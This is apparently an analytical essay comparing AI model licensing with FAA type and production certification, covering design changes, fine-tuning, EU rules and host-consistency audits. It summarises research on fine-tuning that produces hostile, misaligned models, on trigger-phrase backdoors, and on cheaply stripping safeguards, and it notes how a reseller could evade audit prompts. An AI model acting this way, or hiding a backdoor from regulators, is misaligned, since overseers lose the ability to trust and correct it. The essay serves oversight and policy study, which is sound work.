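He says writing the certification basis is perhaps the most threatening problem. The FAA sets thousands of conditions for airliners, many of which address a known way for a flight to go wrong. For example, flight attendants must have an emergency way into the cockpit in case the pilots become incapacitated. AI regulators have no comparable history of accidents to draw on. They might assume that future harms will resemble past ones, or address each danger separately and miss how several small failures combine.

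Even a well-chosen requirement needs a test that reliably shows whether a model meets it. In 2024, Salvador doubted that evaluations were good enough and warned that requirements could end up being chosen to fit the available tests.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities over time. Salvador cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, while chips become cheaper. He put the cost of training a model with the abilities implied by his threshold at over $150 million in 2024. A projection by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security would bring that down to $1 million by 2028. If the threshold stayed fixed, equally capable models would escape review as they came to need less compute, but many more firms would become subject to review as compute became cheaper. Developers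 and legislators have not agreed on a figure either. Anthropic's 2026 framework uses 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Salvador's threshold.

The last problem is delay. Approving a new aircraft type takes years, but Salvador wrote that AI developers released a new generation of models every one to two years and that no lead lasted longer than a year. He expected reviews to become faster with practice, as they did at the Food and Drug Administration, where the median new-drug review fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis that builds on Salvador's scheme, Mark and Scher (2025) also identify slow rulemaking as the largest obstacle to approving models.

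A regulator could adjust the threshold and shorten its reviews as it gains experience. The lack of good requirements and tests is a more serious problem, because without them an approval would show only that the developer had completed a procedure.

### What would the approved design include?

A hospital that uses AI to draft letters to patients relies on more than the model's weights. The deployer gives the model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions for every request. Separate programs called safety filters block certain requests or outputs. The model may also have tools, such as a search of patient records or an email account. Serving software runs the model and connects these parts. Changing any of these components can change what the system does, even if the weights stay the same.

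Salvador's scheme covers "the model itself" and leaves out the systems that companies build with it. This is practical because a regulator can identify the weights file exactly, and one approval could cover every product that uses it. It may also have a legal advantage. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, although US courts have not settled the question.

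However, what a model can do does not depend only on its weights. Salvador mentions "chain of thought", or prompting a model to reason in steps, which improved all sufficiently capable models without changing their weights. Experts had to revise their forecasts overnight. He would therefore test each model with the prompting methods and supporting software available at the time, and test it again as these improved. His deployment card could also require filters or human oversight. In practice, he would approve the weights together with a set of conditions, just as a type certificate combines a design with conditions on its use.

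The alternative is to approve the whole package, including the system prompt, filters, tools and serving software. Aviation gives some support to this. Under British rules, set out in the UK CAA's *21.A.31 Type design*, a design includes the materials, processes and methods of manufacture and assembly needed to make each product conform. An AI design without the filters would omit part of what determines whether two installations behave alike. Approving the package would also mean testing the service people use. Anthropic's framework is closer to this approach, because its test is whether a developer's models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe with their safeguards active.

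A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without its filters and can remove much of its safety training by fine-tuning. Anthropic addresses this through separate security duties, arguing that a model safe to deploy "is not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied". Salvador's approach handles this risk better, since his regulator would examine the weights directly and set security requirements before training began.

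Approving packages would also give the regulator a very large number of designs to review, because one developer's model might be used in thousands of products, each with its own prompt and tools. If the hospital let its system send letters as well as draft them, that would change the package, and the regulator would have to decide whether the change needed a new approval.

### The model as an engine

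Aviation regulators already approve one component, the engine, separately from the aircraft that contains it, under the eCFR's *Part 33 Airworthiness Standards*. The engine maker must show that the engine meets those standards (GPO, 2012) and propose its operating limits. It must also give the owner approved instructions for installing and operating the engine. These include the location of the mountings, the maximum load they can bear and the connections for pipes, wires and cables, according to LegalFix's *§ 33.5*. Later changes to an engine can affect the aircraft, and the FAA's handbook on engine certification, *AC 33-2B* (1993), has a section on such changes.

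The aircraft maker must then get the aircraft approved with the engine installed. For long flights far from a diversion airport, the FAA also approves particular combinations of airplane and engine. Both makers must report on each combination's reliability, normally every month, using data from the whole world fleet.

In AI, the model would correspond to the engine and the finished product to the aircraft. A developer would get approval for the model and supply a manual describing its tested abilities, its known hazards, the filters it needs and the tools it should not be given. The company that built the hospital's letter-writing system would follow the manual and show that the complete system was safe for that purpose. Each company would be responsible for what it knows best, since the developer has the weights and training records and the system's builder knows what the hospital will use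 it for.

With a separate approval for the "engine", a regulator would examine the model before it was built into applications. This would avoid two problems that Salvador sees in regulating only finished applications. Application regulators would lack enough access to the model to judge it, and someone could steal the model, or its developer could use it internally, before any application existed.

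The comparison is weakest at the connection between the model and the product that uses it. An engine connects to an aircraft through a limited number of mountings, pipes and cables, and its maker can state the load each will bear. A language model accepts any text, so no manual could list everything a product might use it for. The combination may also have abilities that neither part has alone. A model that can only describe how to break into a computer network might be able to do it once a product gives it a command line and unlimited attempts.

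An engine also cannot carry people until someone installs it in an aircraft, whereas anyone with access to a model can use it directly. A model's approval would therefore have to cover dangers that an engine's approval leaves to the aircraft maker. A regulator could not examine every product that contains a model, so it would probably exempt most of them from the second approval and leave them to existing law, as Microsoft proposed for applications in 2023.

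| What the regulator approves | What it examines | What it leaves unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | The model's abilities, with the best prompting methods of the day | The prompts, tools and filters in each product, and mistakes in particular uses |
| The developer's whole package | The service that the developer offers | The model after theft or without its filters, and other companies' products |
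| The model as engine and the product as aircraft | The model, the product and the way they work together | Exempt products, and uses that the manual does not foresee |

### Operating limits and general-purpose use

The FAA approves an aircraft for a particular category, such as acrobatic or transport, rather than for every possible use. Under the eCFR rules, it must find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe "for the category in which certification is requested". A restricted category covers aircraft for named purposes, including crop spraying, fish spotting, skywriting and hauling fuel in Alaska. For these aircraft, the FAA can waive requirements it finds inappropriate for the job.

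Limits can also depend on measured reliability. A twin-engine airliner can be approved to fly up to 120 minutes from a diversion airport only if its world fleet has no more than 0.05 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. For up to 180 minutes, the maximum is generally 0.02, and beyond that it is 0.01. The FAA can set these limits because an engine shutdown is easy to recognise and an hour of flight on one aircraft is comparable with an hour on another.

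A regulator could try something similar with an AI agent, letting it work longer without human review as its error rate fell. This might suit a system that only drafts appointment letters. But a general-purpose model can write poetry, debug software and discuss drug doses, and thousands of hours of good poetry would be little evidence that its next answer on doses will be correct. Its overall error rate would depend mostly on what users had happened to ask.

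Engineers who want to put AI into aircraft face a narrower version of this problem. A neural network is a program that learns from data, as language models do. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, describes compliance with an "operational design domain" as a prerequisite for assurance. This means the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as the runways and weather that a landing aid must handle. The paper also cites a review that found no single certification method was enough at every level of safety importance. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts neural networks with conventional aviation software, which engineers can check against strictly defined requirements because the same input reliably gives the same result.

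The FAA's roadmap for AI separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting in use. *Integrating Neurosymbolic AI in Advanced Air Mobility* (2025) explains that learning systems are harder to certify because they are less predictable. A language model with fixed weights belongs in the easier group, but the methods that engineers use for a landing aid still would not work for it because it has no defined purpose.

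Salvador proposed defining categories of deployment, with different requirements for each. His examples include open-weight release, access through other companies' software, use within the developer, and military use. Apart from military use, these categories mostly describe who can reach the model, whereas an aircraft category describes what people will do with the aircraft. People could ask a model on a public website about almost anything.

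A deployment card could prohibit particular uses, but someone would have to notice a breach. A pilot can check the airspeed on an instrument and slow down, but a host reading a user's requests may be unable to recognise a breach, because a person planning a cyberattack may ask the same questions as a person defending against one. Operating limits are therefore more practical for a finished product with a narrow purpose. The builder of the hospital's system could block every use except letters, much as an aircraft in the restricted category may do only certain jobs.

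### Training as both design and manufacture

An aircraft maker can draw a wing, calculate its strength and then build it. Before the FAA tests a prototype, the maker must show that its materials, parts and assembly match the design, and may not then change the prototype before the test. These steps require a design to compare the prototype with.

AI developers have no such document. They choose the model's structure, data and training method, but training produces the weights. Those weights are both the finished design and the first working unit. An inspector could confirm that the developer used the data and code it had declared, but would have no drawing of the correct weights to compare with the result. The developer's choices also give only a rough idea of what the model will be able to do. Salvador points to abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models, although researchers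 dispute whether the jumps are real.

A model can be dangerous before anyone applies to release it. Thieves could copy an unfinished version, and the developer's own staff could start using the model as soon as training ends. An approval required only at release would come too late to address either risk.

The closest protection in aviation is the experimental certificate for prototypes. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that before issuing one, the FAA can demand any information it needs to protect the public, and that the certificate restricts how the company may use the aircraft. The paper uses this example to discuss how governments might oversee companies' internal use of AI. A similar permit could let a developer's staff use a new model for stated purposes while tests continued.

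Salvador's training authorisation would apply earlier than that. A company needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype, but not to build one, because a half-built aircraft in a hangar endangers few people outside it. Mark and Scher likewise propose separate approvals for training a model, releasing its weights and giving customers access to it. They concede that people use language models for purposes "quite distinct" from civil aviation, but still find the FAA's sequence of approvals useful.

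The board would approve training based on a forecast, so the value of its approval would depend on how well developers can predict what a model will do. If they predict badly, the board will have approved a model without knowing what it would do. Most of the protection would then come from the checkpoint tests, even though they have the least precedent in aviation of any part of Salvador's scheme.

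### Approving a model against named risks

A regulator could approve models against a list of named risks instead of judging every possible use, such as poetry, software and medicine. Anthropic's framework has four categories of risk, and a developer would have to show that its model did not create a significant risk of catastrophe in any of them. Type certification also covers only an aircraft's compliance with particular standards, not every harm that a person could do with it.

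A short list would make the certification basis much easier to write. It would probably work best for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where specialists can design realistic tasks and measure how much the model helps. Even there, proof is harder than in aviation, because a test for dangerous abilities has to support the claim that nobody will get the model to do something dangerous, whereas a flight test has to show only that an airliner can climb at the required gradient. Testers may get a reassuring result only because they didn't find the right method. Salvador's repeated tests after release would reduce this weakness but not remove it.

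Loss of control fits the approach less well because it concerns how a model behaves in situations its developer did not expect, so the tests would again have to cover an open-ended range of conditions. Automated research raises the problem of timing, because a model could speed up dangerous work inside the company that trained it without ever being released to the public. Anthropic proposes that developers report on all four risks at least every six months, and that the reports cover any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they offer to customers. The reports would give a regulator information about such a model, but staff could start using it without the regulator's approval.

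The list would also need revision. Anthropic expects that the covered risks may have to change as understanding improves, and a regulator could add new ones, much as the FAA adds special conditions. Until it did, a model could pass every test and still pose an unlisted danger.

An approval of this kind would cover less than a type certificate does. The FAA approves an airliner as fit to carry passengers, which is what airlines buy it for. A model approved against four catastrophic risks could still get drug doses wrong, so a hospital, or the company that built its system, would have to test for that separately.

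## When would a changed model need a new approval?

A regulator that approved an AI model would soon have to deal with changes to it. Developers revise models after release, deployers rewrite the models' instructions, and customers fine-tune models on their own data. Aviation sorts design changes by their effect on safety, and an AI regulator could copy much of that system. But the system only works if engineers can tell which parts of a design a change will affect, and that is much harder with an AI model.

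### Aviation's ladder of design changes

The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* divides changes into minor and major. A minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The definition depends on a change's effect, not its size, so replacing one small bracket can be a major change if the wing's strength depends on it.

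The FAA can accept a method for approving minor changes, so that a company doesn't have to send it data before each one is approved. For a major change, the company must submit data that describe and justify the change, and must show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules.

The type certificate holder can get a major change approved by amending its certificate or applying for a supplemental one. Anyone else must apply for a supplemental type certificate, under the eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*. If the change is extensive enough, the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires whoever proposes it to apply for a new type certificate.

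| Change | Who applies | Who answers for the changed design |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Usually the type certificate holder, using a method the FAA accepts | The type certificate holder |
| Major, by the holder | The holder, for an amended or supplemental certificate | The holder |
| Major, by someone else | That person or company, for a supplemental certificate | The new holder for the change, and the original holder for the rest |
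| Extensive enough to need a new investigation | Whoever proposes the change, for a new type certificate | The holder of the new certificate |

According to the FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, the holder of a supplemental certificate has much the same continuing duties as the original manufacturer. The holder must supply additions to the flight manual and produce any design change that an airworthiness directive requires. A workshop that adds a cargo door therefore can't leave later problems with the door to the original manufacturer.

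The FAA also decides which edition of the safety rules a changed aircraft must meet. An applicant must normally meet the rules in force when it applies, but may use older ones for parts the change does not affect, or if the change is not "significant". A change is automatically significant if it does not keep the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

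The FAA must consider all earlier relevant changes when it decides whether a new change is significant. The FAA (2000) adopted this approach because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more products with many accumulated changes. A company could amend one certificate repeatedly until the aircraft differed substantially from the original, even though no single change was large.

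Congress has since required the manufacturer of a large airliner to tell the FAA about any design change that would materially alter the safety information it has already submitted. This requirement covers amended type certificates but not supplemental ones. An AI law that copied this exemption would leave out most companies that fine-tune other developers' models.

### Five AI changes on the ladder

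Where an AI change falls in the table depends partly on what the regulator approved. New prompts, filters and tools would not be design changes if the regulator had approved only the weights. The table assumes that it approved the weights, prompts, filters and tools together.

| AI change | Likely step | Likely applicant | What could move it up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Minor | Deployer | Up, if the prompt gives the model a new task or more authority |
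| New safety filter | Minor if stricter, major if looser | Developer, host or deployer | Up, if a stricter filter blocks something the service needs |
| Fine-tune by a customer | Major, with a supplemental certificate | Customer | Down, if tests show no appreciable effect |
| Added tools or memory | Major, and often significant | Whoever adds them | Down, if the tool can only look up harmless information |
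| New model generation | New type certificate | Developer | Down, if it is a light revision of an approved model |

If the hospital tells its letter-writing system to use shorter sentences, the change is minor. But the hospital could also use an equally short instruction to make the system answer patients' questions about drug doses, which would create a hazard nobody had tested for.

Aviation requires approval even for a design change that corrects an unsafe condition. An AI company that discovers a way around its model's safety filter may need to fix the filter within hours, so the regulator would have to agree a method for such repairs beforehand. The filter's approval should apply only to the version of the model it was tested with. The FAA similarly limits approval of a major engine change to one engine configuration, unless the applicant shows that the change is compatible with others.

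Suppose the regulator approved the hospital's system on the assumption that a doctor would read every letter. Connecting the system to an email account that sends letters automatically would make that assumption false, so the change would be significant by the FAA's definition. Memory, which keeps information from one conversation for use in later ones, is harder to classify because it could gradually change what the system does after approval without any further design change.

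A new generation usually begins with a new pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. Tests of the old weights are then poor evidence about the new ones, so a full investigation makes sense. A series of updates that all start from the same pre-trained model is harder to classify. The FAA's practice of counting earlier changes would help, because ten modest updates could together produce a very different model.

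### Small fine-tunes with broad effects

A supplemental certificate saves work because the original evidence still holds for the parts of the aircraft that the change doesn't affect. After fine-tuning, no part of a model's behaviour can be assumed unaffected, because the same weights contribute to many tasks and training for one can alter behaviour in others.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

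The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Neither dataset produced a similar effect. A regulator who inspected only the code could not have told the harmful dataset of insecure code from the harmless one.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the same pattern in downloadable models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports, and some gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40 percent of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. In a larger model, they produced it by training only a "rank-1 adapter", a very small add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged.

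Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards directly. In an earlier paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then followed almost any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened its safeguards, but less.

These percentages come from questions chosen to reveal the problem, so they don't show how often a fine-tuned model would misbehave in normal use. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may respond differently. But the experiments show that a fine-tune can't safely be exempted from review just because it used few training examples or changed few weights.

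### The European Commission's one-third test

The European Union's AI Act requires a decision about modified models, although it does not license them. It imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, broadly the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

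Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. It set the threshold relative to the original compute because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. It expected few modifications to meet this threshold at first.

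A modifier who becomes a provider must document only the modification and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and its new provider must notify the Commission and take on the additional safety duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce providers' duties with fines (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

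The Commission gives an approximate formula for the training compute of many language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, which are mostly weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) used in training. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- **Original training:** 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- **One-third threshold:** 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.
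- **A hospital's fine-tune on 100 million tokens of old letters:** 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The fine-tune uses one fifty-thousandth of the threshold compute. Since P is the same in both calculations, the test compares only quantities of data, and the hospital would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider.

If the hospital does not know the original training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a different threshold for models without systemic risk. It generally treats a model as general-purpose above 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²². The hospital would reach this with about 80 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on one trillion tokens would therefore make the hospital a provider if the developer kept its training compute secret, but not if the developer published it.

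The test would miss a fine-tune like the one that made GPT-4o hostile. If each of the 6,000 examples contained 500 tokens, for a total of 3 million, training the 70-billion-parameter model on them once would use about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. The test would also miss a change such as giving the model an email account, which uses no training compute.

The Commission could still find a significant change in such a case, because the one-third test is only indicative. But its *General FAQ* describes the threshold more firmly, assuring companies that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, warn that the test may miss changes that need little compute but substantially alter a model's risks. They describe a company that sells chatbots based on GPT-4, adding its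 own prompts and a search of each customer's documents. The company concluded that it was not the model's provider, but decided to keep technical documentation anyway.

It may also be unclear who made the modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service, the customer chooses the data, but the developer keeps the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually and suggests that control of the weights may be important. A licensing regulator might likewise make the developer responsible for fine-tunes on its service, since the customer often cannot inspect the resulting model.

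The Commission treats a provider's own updates differently, counting every version developed from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. In its online answers about the Act, the Commission explains that nobody has yet found a good boundary between relevant and irrelevant changes, and that this approach gives companies legal certainty. The provider must keep assessing systemic risks throughout the model's life, and must add the compute used in later training to the total that determines whether the model is presumed to pose such risks.

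Treating every version from the same pre-training run as one model works for duties that continue after release, but it would work badly for a licence. Approval of the first version would automatically cover every later one, including one with far greater abilities. A licensing regulator would need something closer to the FAA's review of accumulated changes.

### What should trigger a review?

A regulator could require separate approval for every major change, as the FAA does. It would then examine the altered model before anyone used it, and it would be clear who was responsible for each change. But fine-tuning is much cheaper than rebuilding an aircraft, and one popular model could have thousands of modified versions. Since fine-tuning can affect any part of a model's behaviour, each review might have to repeat most of the original tests. Reviewing every fine-tune would be practical only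 for a few high-risk uses.

Another option is to agree on permitted changes in advance. The AI Act does something similar for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement. As Endal and colleagues explain, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. According to Mayer Brown, a 2026 amendment delays the duties for these uses until 2 December 2027, so there is little experience of how well the definition works.

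Advance agreement works well for changes to prompts, filters and routine repairs. For example, the hospital could have permission to change the style of its letters but not to add medical advice. Advance agreement works less well for fine-tuning, because a description of the training data may not predict its effect on the model. In the GPT-4o experiment, permission to "fine-tune on code" would have covered both the harmless and the harmful datasets.

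The regulator could instead require a fixed set of tests after each change, and reopen the approval if the results moved outside an agreed range. This is the only option that measures the effect of a change directly, and automation could make it practical for every fine-tune. The tests would have to cover behaviour as well as capability. GPT-4o could already write insecure code before the researchers trained it to do so, so a capability test might have shown no change. Tests of how often it refused harmful requests and how it answered ordinary questions would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

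Even those checks can fail. In another version of their experiment, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. The model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and otherwise appeared normal. A modifier acting in bad faith could hide a change this way, so the regulator would also need access to the training data and the power to investigate.

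The best arrangement would probably combine limits agreed in advance with compulsory tests. Prompts and filters could change within those limits, every fine-tune would go through the tests, and new tools that let a system act without human review would require a new application. The one-third test could remain as a backstop, requiring a full review of very large modifications whatever their test results. On a hosted service, the developer could run the tests before releasing a fine-tuned version to the customer. Once people can download the weights, however, no company can require the tests.

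## What is there to certify in production when copies are exact?

The FAA certifies a manufacturer's production system because any aircraft can leave the factory different from the approved design. Copies of an AI model's weights don't vary in this way, but hosts that load the same weights can deliver noticeably different results. A regulator that has approved a model may therefore still have reason to certify the running service that people use.

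### The argument from exact copies

The case against certifying production has four steps:

1. Aviation certifies production because each aircraft can depart from its approved design.
2. A computer can copy a model's weights bit for bit.
3. A hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, can confirm the match. If even one bit of the copy is wrong, its hash will almost certainly differ from the original's.
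4. Approving the original weights therefore approves every copy.

Copying is also quick. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, according to *Born To Be Agentic*. If each parameter takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte. On a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, the copying time is:

- **Size of the file:** 10¹² parameters × 8 bits = 8 × 10¹² bits.
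- **Time to send it:** 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, however much the developer spent on training. Once the FAA has approved a factory, it can do much less checking of individual aircraft, but an AI regulator would not even need to approve the copying process.

The first three steps are sound, but the fourth is true only of the file. A hash identifies the weights on a disk, not how a host runs them. A host that rounds the weights to save memory will fail a hash check even if the model behaves almost exactly as before, while one that runs the original weights with faulty software will pass. Customers of a hosted model can't check the hash themselves because they never receive the file.

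### How hosts change a model without retraining it

A host decides how precisely to store the weights, which chips to use and which software will run the model. It may quantise the weights, storing each one with fewer bits. Going from eight bits to four would shrink the trillion-parameter file to half a terabyte, so the host would need less memory. The serving software arranges each conversation in the format the model learned in training and then selects each token of the answer.

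Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures the combined effect of these choices. It sends 4,000 requests to each host of Kimi K2 and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. The main score concerns tool calls, which are structured requests to use another program, such as a search engine:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of requests for which both services make a tool call. FP is the number for which only the host's version makes one, and FN is the number for which only Moonshot's does. If the two always match, the score is 100 percent. Moonshot's own results vary between runs, and its service averaged 84 percent against itself over repeated runs of one version of K2, so the company accepted scores above 80 percent.

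In the results for that version, dated 15 November 2025, 12 of 14 other deployments met the standard. The two that failed were hosted by Groq, which scored 69.52 percent, and Nebius, which scored 50.60 percent. Moonshot also checked whether each tool call had the correct format. Groq got every format right, while six deployments that had met the first standard got only 72 to 76 percent right. A regulator using only one of these measures would have missed some faulty deployments.

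An engineer who ran K2 with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, traced some of the causes. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, he reports only 218 valid tool calls on his first attempt, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The software had left out a marker that prompts the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the user's text instead. It had also turned empty messages into stray code and rejected some tool calls because their labels differed slightly from the expected format.

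Moonshot and the engineer corrected the message formatting without retraining the model, and the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools the user had not made available. Moonshot's own service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked. Anyone who had downloaded the weights and checked their hash would still have lacked part of the product Moonshot sold.

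Hosts can differ widely on other tasks too. Simon Willison published a chart by the testing company Artificial Analysis that compares 11 hosts of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B on a mathematics competition. Six hosts scored 93.3 percent, and the lowest scored 36.7 percent.

A developer can also serve its own model badly. Three faults reduced the quality of Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025):

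- A routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some outputs from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for four days, and from Sonnet 4 for more than a week.
- A fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault that made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and write code with obvious errors. Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of chip and had strict standards for keeping the results equivalent. Even so, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that one problem with Sonnet 4 lasted from 5 August to 4 September, and that users' reports helped the company isolate the bugs. The faults were in the infrastructure, so a regulator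 who had checked the weights on every server would have found nothing wrong.

### Audits from outside

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that hosts have a reason to secretly substitute a cheaper model, because large models are expensive to run. Customers see only the answers, which vary between requests even when the host runs the promised model. Auditors therefore compare samples of answers statistically.

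Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one of the earlier tests. They collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from a host, and the same number from a reference copy of the weights. They then calculated the distance between the two sets:

D = M(reference, reference) + M(host, host) − 2 × M(reference, host)

M is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, and D is close to zero. A larger D means the host's answers follow a different pattern.

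In simulations, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting changes such as quantisation. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tried it on 31 endpoints (the addresses to which customers' software sends requests), which were run by nine companies and served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers inconsistent with the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Each audit cost less than $1.

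A difference in outputs doesn't prove that a service is worse. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between how much two hosts' outputs differed and the gap in their scores. If a service failed the comparison, a regulator would still need to test whatever the approval was meant to protect.

Newer methods are cheap enough to run continuously. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each service returned for the next token and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14.

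Chauvin and colleagues could not tell whether a change came from new weights or from new chips or software. Only 23 percent of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, supplied the probabilities their method needed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method, tested on 131 endpoints, that needs only the text of the answers.

Chauvin and colleagues asked two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, about earlier suspected changes. Both declined to give details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A production certificate holder could not lawfully keep comparable changes from the FAA.

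Unofficial resellers can be much less reliable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints at three "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting how they obtain it. Eleven failed a test of the model's identity. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent of questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37 percent through the resellers. Some resold models scored nearly twice as high as the official version for harmfulness, while others scored lower.

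Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, reduced the cost of an audit to less than five US cents. They send 250 requests built from five simple prompts, such as asking the model to pick a number from a list, because models differ in which answers they give most often. The method usually detected when a reseller had replaced one of 16 models with another, but a change in settings could cause a false alarm. A dishonest reseller could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model.

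### How much variation should a regulator allow?

A regulator can't simply require identical answers, because an honest host often fails to reproduce its own. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes giving an open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero, so the model should always have chosen the most probable next token. It gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

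The cause was rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total:

- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A host processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. One customer's answer may therefore depend on how busy the server is. The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test, however, the new code took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

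The number and version of the chips a model runs on can also change its answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In models that reason in steps, a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning and sometimes a less accurate result.

Aircraft parts vary too, and engineers specify how far each may differ from its nominal dimensions. Moonshot found a comparable tolerance by measuring how much its own service varied between runs. A regulator could measure a reference installation in the same way and require every other installation to stay within the range it found. It would need a separate range for each important behaviour, since a host could reproduce a model's tool calls correctly and still weaken its refusals of harmful requests.

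Karvonen and colleagues found a way to make the range much narrower. A computer generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed. If the host and the checker use the same seed, the checker can run the host's answer through a trusted copy of the model and see which token the copy would have chosen at each point. More than 98 percent of tokens match exactly. With 300 tokens, the method separated a model quantised to four bits from the correct one almost perfectly. It was worse at detecting a small change in temperature when the comparison had to allow for different Nvidia chips.

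Unlike an outside auditor, a regulator could order hosts to share their seeds. But the checker also needs the model's weights. If the developer keeps them private, it would have to do the checking itself or give the regulator secure access.

### One flaw in every copy

Exact copying changes how defects spread. A poor weld may affect only one aircraft, while a design error affects the whole fleet. A defect in a model's weights is always a design error, and every copy has it from the first day. If the model tends to recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, every hospital that uses it for drug advice faces the same risk. An attacker who finds a prompt that defeats one copy's safeguards can try it on all the others.

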